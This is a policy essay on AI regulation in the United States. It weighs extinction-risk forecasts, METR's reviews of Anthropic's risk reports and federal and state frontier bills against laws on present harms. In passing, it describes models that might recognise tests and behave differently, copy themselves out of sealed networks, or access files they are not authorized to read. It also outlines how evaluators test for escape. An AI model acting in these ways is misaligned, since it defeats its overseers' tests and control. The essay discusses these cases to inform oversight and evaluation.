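In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine three ways to justify a forecast of extinction by AI and find none adequate. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do when they estimate the risk of a car crash, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of cases. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they calculate whether an asteroid will hit Earth, but nobody has a theory of AI as good as the physics of asteroids. The third is personal judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for restricting what people and companies may do.

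Forecasters reply that some people have excellent forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record on ordinary events reveals little about skill with very rare ones. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, shows why. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the forecast is a hundred times too high, but the expected penalty is only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, which a few lucky guesses on other questions would hide.

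Waiting won't settle the matter either. The AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 implies a 97% chance of avoiding it, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance. Because these chances are so close, humanity's survival to 2100 would give almost no new reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

Forecasters can be tested on nearer events, though, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked how its tournament participants had done. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. It did so in July. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This makes it harder to rely on the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher one is right, because participants'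 accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with how worried they were about the long term.

Thorstad, the philosopher who argued that high risk makes the future less valuable, also doubts that the risk is high. He notes that Ord's estimates for the next hundred years rise as the evidence gets thinner, from 1 in a million for asteroids to 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. Thorstad suspects that concern has moved to AI partly because the subject is so hard to study. An effective altruist can reply that the estimates would follow the same pattern if new technologies really are more dangerous. Humanity has survived asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, so that risk per century must be small, and no such record exists for AI. Both explanations fit, so the pattern is a reason to distrust the 1 in 10 estimate but doesn't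 show whether it is too high.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes a claim used in many extinction arguments, that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Sustaining the steady improvement in computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall on whatever part of the process is hardest to speed up, such as building chip factories.

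This objection is now partly testable because AI does some of the research. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic, one of which is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up research, but its results are hard to interpret. Faster research today doesn't refute Thorstad, since his bottlenecks could appear later, but it makes certainty about them harder to justify.

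A broader reply to all these critics is that officials, like anyone who sets a budget, have to guess at probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that officials should choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That works well for inexpensive measures such as incident reporting, but not for a long pause in AI development. A pause is plainly worthwhile if the risk is 20% and may well not be if it is 0.12%, depending on how much the pause would lower the risk.

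### Low risk, inadequate evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that someone can accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic breaks its case about misalignment into claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout their behaviour. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

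*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its July models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. The reviewers gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company removed nothing.

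METR had reasoned in a similar way in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

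Someone can think a model is probably safe because it isn't very capable, and still find the direct evidence of its safety inconclusive. Similarly, a doctor can think a patient is probably healthy because the disease is rare at that age, and still find the scan too blurry to read. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

By November, METR was less comfortable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check such judgments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),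 saying it could help competitors move faster. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify properly, and that the field first needs far more published evidence. She wants outside scientists to be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own view. This would also help legislators, who otherwise have to choose which expert to trust.

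### A hiring tool and a model that might escape

Suppose an employer wants to test a hiring tool for discrimination before using it. An auditor runs it on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women, and it selects 300 men and 210 women. The women's selection rate is 70% of the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is generally evidence of adverse impact. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this big would arise by chance about four times in a million. With 200 applications and the same selection rates, a gap that big would arise by chance about one time in seven, so a small employer could easily miss a biased tool.

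An auditor can test a hiring tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the results differ, sex or something that signals it is the cause. If they don't, the tool may still penalise women for, say, gaps in employment, so the employer still has to ask whether it rewards qualities that the job requires. How much weight the government gives to unequal results also depends on politics. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement against unintended disparities.

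Now suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model might escape its control. An evaluator would need to answer three questions:

- Could the model do it? A tester can put it in a sealed copy of the company's network and see whether it can copy itself out, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down.
- Would it try? A tester can leave apparent opportunities, such as a password in an open file, during ordinary work.
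- Would the safeguards stop it? A separate team can try to defeat them, with the model's help.

If a model copies itself out of a sealed network, that is solid evidence that it can do so, at least under those conditions, and the evidence exists before any harm. Finding no attempts is much less informative. If the model makes no attempt in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran the model on a million tasks a day would see 3,000 attempts daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials that resembled real use, all without an attempt.

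Tests might not show how a model will behave in real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is monitoring models during real work. This is a good idea for hiring software too, since an employer's future applicants may differ from its past ones. If monitoring catches a failure, an employer can stop using a biased tool and reconsider the people it rejected, but a developer that detects a model's escape may not be able to reverse it.

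An auditor can show that a hiring tool has a particular disparity, and an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Nobody can prove that a capable model is safe, just as no employer can prove that its hiring tool is fair in every respect. The remaining argument is about who must show what after an evaluator finds a dangerous ability. Under US employment law, once applicants prove a large disparity, the employer has to justify the practice that caused it. Developers could face the same kind of burden if tests showed that a model was able to escape.

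### Acting before the proof is in

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should base AI rules on rigorous evidence and do more to produce it. They want incentives for testing before release, more transparency from companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. They also want to know how much risk AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Narayanan and Alondra Nelson co-wrote the paper, which shows that the idea also appeals to people who doubt the extinction forecasts.

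In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that politicians can use a high standard of evidence as an excuse for delay, as happened when tobacco companies kept calling for more research on smoking. British and American researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by 1950, but cigarette packets in the United States carried no warning until 1966. Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that they can measure and that have happened before. This criticism applies to evidence about loss of dignity as well as loss of control over AI.

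The two papers largely agree. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and most of their proposals would produce the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues want. They disagree mainly about what should happen until that evidence is available.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and whose latest edition appeared in February 2026, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

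There are examples of both mistakes. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm. Advocates of early action like to cite nuclear power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* claims that the United States did not wait for a reactor to melt down before it created an independent regulator. Congress did regulate nuclear power early, but until the mid-1970s the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted the industry. By then the country had already had several reactor accidents, including one in Idaho that killed three people in 1961.

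One compromise is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger which response. A company might promise to add safeguards or delay a release if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Sceptics give up little because they don't expect models to meet the condition, and people who are worried get a commitment before the danger arrives. The weakness is that it can be hard to tell whether a model has met the condition. METR could conclude only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed a threshold the company had set for itself, and outsiders can't reach a firmer conclusion while the most useful evidence stays secret.

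## What laws does each side want, and are they compatible?

People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly want laws about powerful models, covering who may train one, what tests it must pass and who can stop it. People who work on present harms mostly want laws about how AI is used, such as in hiring or companionship. A legislature can pass both kinds, and California has. The agendas conflict in a few places, most seriously over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a federal law on frontier models could also cancel state laws that protect children or job applicants.

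### Controls on frontier models

Governments can regulate frontier models at several stages, starting with the chips. American companies need a federal licence to sell the most advanced chips to China, but this control works only if officials know where the chips end up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that a company called Megaspeed had allegedly diverted to China, and that Huang said he hadn't known.

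Most laws on frontier models use a computing threshold to decide which models to cover. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations, which was the threshold in Biden's order and is now in California law. Regulators can estimate this figure before training starts, which they can't do for dangerous abilities. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

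Anyone who copies a model's trained parameters, or weights, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Security rules for weights therefore guard against spies, criminals and the model copying itself to outside computers. They don't stop a developer from publishing the weights on purpose.

Pre-deployment evaluation alone only produces information, so a company can release a model despite a worrying result. Under a licensing system, the company cannot release the model until a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. But a medicines regulator can look at trials on patients with the disease, while tests of a model can miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

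If a dangerous model is released, a regulator might order the developer to shut it down. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named after the same idea. Such an order works only if the developer runs every copy on its own computers, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines.

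A pause would stop the training of models above some limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Anyone who drafts such a ban has to define "superintelligence" carefully, because federal agencies now use the word for ordinary software.

Pacing, a milder option, would slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. The statement does not call for a slowdown itself. More than 1,300 people signed, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Representative George Whitesides. Whitesides responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the Center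 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to track how much AI research is done by AI systems. The bill would also let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures.

In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

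A fixed wait slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. If each generation of models takes 120 days, adding a 90-day wait cuts the pace from three generations a year to fewer than two. If automated research shortens a generation to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace from twelve a year to three. The wait would therefore have the most effect in the situation that worries Amodei, provided that someone can say which models count as "much stronger".

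### Rules for how people use AI

Near-term rules usually apply to whoever puts AI to a particular use, whatever the size of the model.

| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A company records whom a system may affect, what could go wrong and how it will respond | The company often grades its own work |
| Anti-discrimination duty | An employer, lender or landlord must avoid unjustified differences between groups | Someone has to choose which differences matter |
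| Privacy rights | People can see, correct or delete their data, or refuse some uses | Each person has to approach each company |
| Limits on chatbots for minors | A provider checks ages, blocks some content or keeps children off | Age checks collect more personal data, and some children get round them |
| Labelling | A publisher discloses that a voice, image or person is artificial | Fraudsters ignore it |
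| Worker protections | An employer gives notice of AI that replaces or monitors staff | Notice doesn't save a job |
| Enforcement of existing law | An agency or attorney general sues under consumer or civil-rights law | The harm has usually happened already |

Congress has enacted very little of this. In June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on sexual deepfakes. The Senate had also passed the DEFIANCE Act in January, which would let victims of such images sue. A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito would prohibit using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and would require callers to disclose an AI voice that imitates a human. As of February, the bill had been introduced but had not advanced, according to Steptoe.

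On discrimination, Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would require independent audits of algorithms used in consequential decisions, before and after companies deploy them. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require providers to verify users' ages. A month earlier, the two senators had introduced one of the toughest bills on frontier models.

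### The federal frontier bills

That bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to serving both agendas. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme for the most powerful models, and companies that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's opening section, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), mentions civil liberties and labour markets alongside national security. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works to prevent human extinction by AI, likes the bill for other reasons. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and could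 recommend measures as drastic as nationalisation. The recommendations would be due within 360 days, and Congress would still have to decide what to do with them.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in more detail how a frontier law would work. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

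1. giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people couldn't get from public sources;
2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act would base a developer's duties on its size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Penalties would reach $1 million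 per violation per day.

The July text defines "good enough" by an expected-value test, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. At the government's usual value for a statistical life, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing every American is an expected loss of about $466 billion. Read literally, the test would pass a model with that risk if its expected benefits were $500 billion. The definition doesn't specify whose lives count. Including people abroad would make the test more than twenty times stricter, and including future generations would make it stricter still.

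The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training keeps getting more efficient, the department would need to lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models.

In November, Trahan released a revised version that also covers risks from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Obernolte has not formally joined it. Two stronger proposals followed within two weeks, and the table compares them with the earlier ones.

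| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Testing is mandatory | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Government could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | July version in House committees; revised version released in November |
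| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards; Commerce could block them | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills. Evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The earlier test matters because a model could help build its successor before it was released. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She describes it modestly in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release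 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), as clear rules and "an outside set of eyes" for companies that should have "done their homework".

Its main defect is that most measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three. Anyone who agrees would want the order reversed, or at least want the testing to start sooner.

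Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". Hashim and colleagues note that a licence would largely formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so on this point the executive branch has moved faster than Congress.

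None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### One model, two products

Suppose a very large developer releases a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A start-up uses it to build a companion chatbot that becomes popular with teenagers in California. A software firm uses it to build a hiring tool and sells it to an employer in New York City. Suppose also that Congress had passed all three of the newest approaches, including the July version of FRONTIER, and that they were in effect.

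| Rules | Who must act, and when | What they must do | What the rules would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer, before release and after serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model; report incidents to the state | Whether the precautions are good enough |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, continuously | Follow its framework; hire an auditor and a licensed verifier | Harm to one user at a time |
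| MONITOR Act | Developer, before release | Obtain approval | Much of what the start-up and the employer do later |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer, before internal use and before release | Admit government evaluators; meet federal standards | Most bias in hiring |
| California's companion-chatbot law (in force) | Start-up, while the chatbot runs | Keep a protocol for suicidal users; remind minors to take breaks; shield them from sexual content | Whether the model could help someone make a weapon |
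| New York City's hiring law (in force) | Employer, before use and yearly | Obtain a bias audit by race and sex, publish a summary and tell applicants | Bias by age or disability |

If the chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to kill themselves over two years, there would be more than the 50 victims in the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. But these would be 60 separate incidents, with no weapon, autonomous crime or escape, so they would not legally count as a catastrophe. The families would have to rely on the companion-chatbot law, which lets injured users sue the provider, and on ordinary consumer and negligence law.

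If the model behind the hiring tool has learned to mark down people with gaps in their careers, the city's audit may show that the tool selects fewer women, and the employer can then stop using it. But every other firm that builds on the same model may inherit the fault, and none of the three newest federal bills clearly obliges the developer to look for it. One test of the model might spare hundreds of employers from having to find the fault separately. Near-term advocates therefore have some reason to want duties on developers as well as on users.

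Conversely, a model that behaved well in its tests might get access to the employer's network and start copying files it isn't authorized to read. A bias audit would find nothing wrong, because the mix of accepted and rejected applicants would look about right. Only monitoring and incident reporting of the kind in frontier bills would be likely to alert a regulator.

No rule in the table forbids something that another requires, so the developer, the start-up and the employer could each comply with all the rules that apply to them. Each set of rules also covers a failure that the others would probably miss. Compliance costs would be significant, especially for the start-up, but most of the frontier duties fall on a few very large companies.

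### Tools that both sides could share

The two sides could use the same system for reporting incidents. Judging by its name, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act covers only that subject. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its own security team recorded it, which would have missed both states' deadlines.

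However, the state laws might not have covered that breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that these laws define critical incidents partly by actual death, injury or loss, and that a federal draft in June dropped this condition. The July FRONTIER text lists "loss of control" without requiring injury, so the breach would have been more likely to count. A teenager's death after months with a chatbot would not count under any of these texts. Legislators could add such cases to the same reporting system without weakening it, though those cases would need different investigators.

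Both sides also want outside audits, which have the same weakness on either agenda because the company usually picks and pays the auditor. The July FRONTIER text allows payment but forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and it requires verifiers to show they are independent of the industry. Illinois legislators made third-party audits the distinctive part of their own frontier bill, SB 315, in May 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the June federal draft would have extended the idea to audits twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability. An auditor who can't be sued for a careless report has less reason to be careful, which ought to concern both civil-rights lawyers and people who fear extinction.

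Whistleblower protection is cheaper and harder to object to. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer who reports that a chatbot is harming children would need protection from another law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover reports of violations of federal law as well as dangers to public safety.

Liability makes developers pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent even harms that regulators haven't anticipated. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Democrats were working on liability and catastrophic risk at the same time. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the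 Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic risks the same day that Trahan released her liability draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Liability works much better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is only $1 billion, and it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Liability provides no incentive to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Effective altruists can support liability laws, but they have good reason to want testing and the power to block a release as well.

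### Open models and scarce staff

The developer of an open model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Universities can then inspect the model for bias, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company, and small firms can use it without paying a large AI company. But nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so a regulator worried about weapons or loss of control may refuse to license a release that would help with privacy and competition.

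Publishing model weights is a real point of conflict, though opinion doesn't divide neatly between the two sides. People who campaign against sexual deepfakes also dislike software that anyone can strip of its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's July text is fairly lenient. It treats publishing weights as one kind of change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and its spending threshold exempts almost every university and small developer. A strict licensing law would burden them more, particularly if the computing threshold stayed fixed while training costs fell.

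The other practical conflict is over qualified testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring CAISI to approve each model is only as strong as the agency's staff and equipment. If the agency can't keep up, it has to delay releases or approve them without adequate testing. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing.

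Examining new models needn't require many staff. If five companies each released four major models a year, and ten people spent six weeks on each model, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. Stationing inspectors inside every company would require more people, and good inspectors can earn far higher salaries in industry. But few of them would otherwise work on near-term enforcement, such as investigating unfair lenders, which relies mainly on lawyers and investigators in state governments and consumer agencies. The two agendas would therefore compete more for a legislature's money than for the same employees.

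### The fight over state laws

Federal pre-emption of state law is a better test of whether the agendas compete. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. States have passed most of the existing rules on chatbots, privacy and hiring, so a broad ceiling would replace these near-term protections with whatever the federal law contained. People who think extinction matters far more than anything else might be expected to accept that trade if the law's rules for frontier AI were good enough.

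Both sides opposed Congress's 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, but this didn't test whether their agendas are compatible, because the proposal offered neither side anything. The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws and no federal rules to replace them. Senate procedure restricts such bills to budgetary matters, so the Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Amodei called ten years "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Child-safety campaigners, AI safety groups and 40 attorneys general also objected. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

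States kept legislating on AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill stricter than its successors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that those successors relied more on transparency and less on liability, and would require major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, in September 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act the same month.

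Colorado's AI Act passed before either of them but fared worse. Trump's order singled it out, and before the act took effect, the state replaced it with the weaker notice law. This was the near-term agenda's biggest defeat of 2026, and frontier safety laws played no part in it. The people who brought about the change wanted fewer rules for companies, and many of them also oppose frontier rules.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes how it combined serious frontier rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the draft would spare laws on companion chatbots and laws of general application, but might override state laws on frontier developers.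 The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that existing frontier laws such as Illinois's would survive.

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws. If DLA Piper is right, Haworth overstates the danger to existing chatbot laws. But development and use are hard to separate. The ban might have blocked a state law requiring developers to train models not to encourage self-harm, because such a law would regulate development in order to protect children.

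Even some people who worry about catastrophe objected to the draft's pre-emption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed pre-emption, partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection, according to ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping pre-emption. Both rejected the bargain, perhaps partly to save state frontier laws, but Steinhauser also defended state laws that do nothing about extinction.

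The sponsors compromised and, seven weeks later, introduced the draft's frontier section as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It would protect most state laws on near-term harms while still limiting what California could require of frontier developers.

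Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI laws have a reasonable case. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A model released on the internet reaches every state at once, and no state can test it against classified knowledge of weapons. But these points support strong federal rules on testing much more than they support overriding a state's rules on hiring software, which an employer can follow in one state and not another. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a package that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and, in exchange, override state laws.

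Anthropic tried a similar exchange. In October *Politico* obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster, with over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
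- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.
- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
- Federal law would override some state AI laws.

Anthropic called these "sensible policies" and said it had advocated them since June. The imminence condition is a serious weakness for anyone who fears loss of control, because a test can show that a model is able to escape but rarely that it is about to. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei's plan a few weeks later was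 stronger in one important respect, because it would let the government intervene in risky training.

By December the newest bills had dropped the bargain. None of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Representative Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Republicans who want a single national standard may still insist on pre-emption before voting for any of these bills, and a bill with one Republican sponsor is far from passing.

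California may act before Congress does. A report that Newsom commissioned, published on 18 November, recommends letting the state cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under a federal floor, California could adopt those powers and keep its companion-chatbot law. Under a federal ceiling on frontier rules, it might keep only the chatbot law, and under a moratorium like the one in 2025, it could enforce neither.

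## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Talk of extinction probably doesn't draw the public's attention from present harms. In the largest experiments on the question, headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe without reliably making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is much less certain for legislators, editors and funders, because nobody has run a comparable test on them.

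The distraction hypothesis, that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, needs three premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention, money and time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up some of these.
3. Whatever it uses would otherwise have gone to present AI harms.

The first two are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the third. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that attention is finite and that people copy one another in choosing where to direct it. But the subjects they feared would lose attention included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If talk of extinction draws attention from those subjects, it takes none from the victims of biased software. It could even help reduce present harms, if a legislator who first noticed AI because of a frightening headline later wrote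 a bill about deepfakes.

The answer may also differ between levels, because some things are scarcer than others.

| Level | What is scarce | What distraction would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
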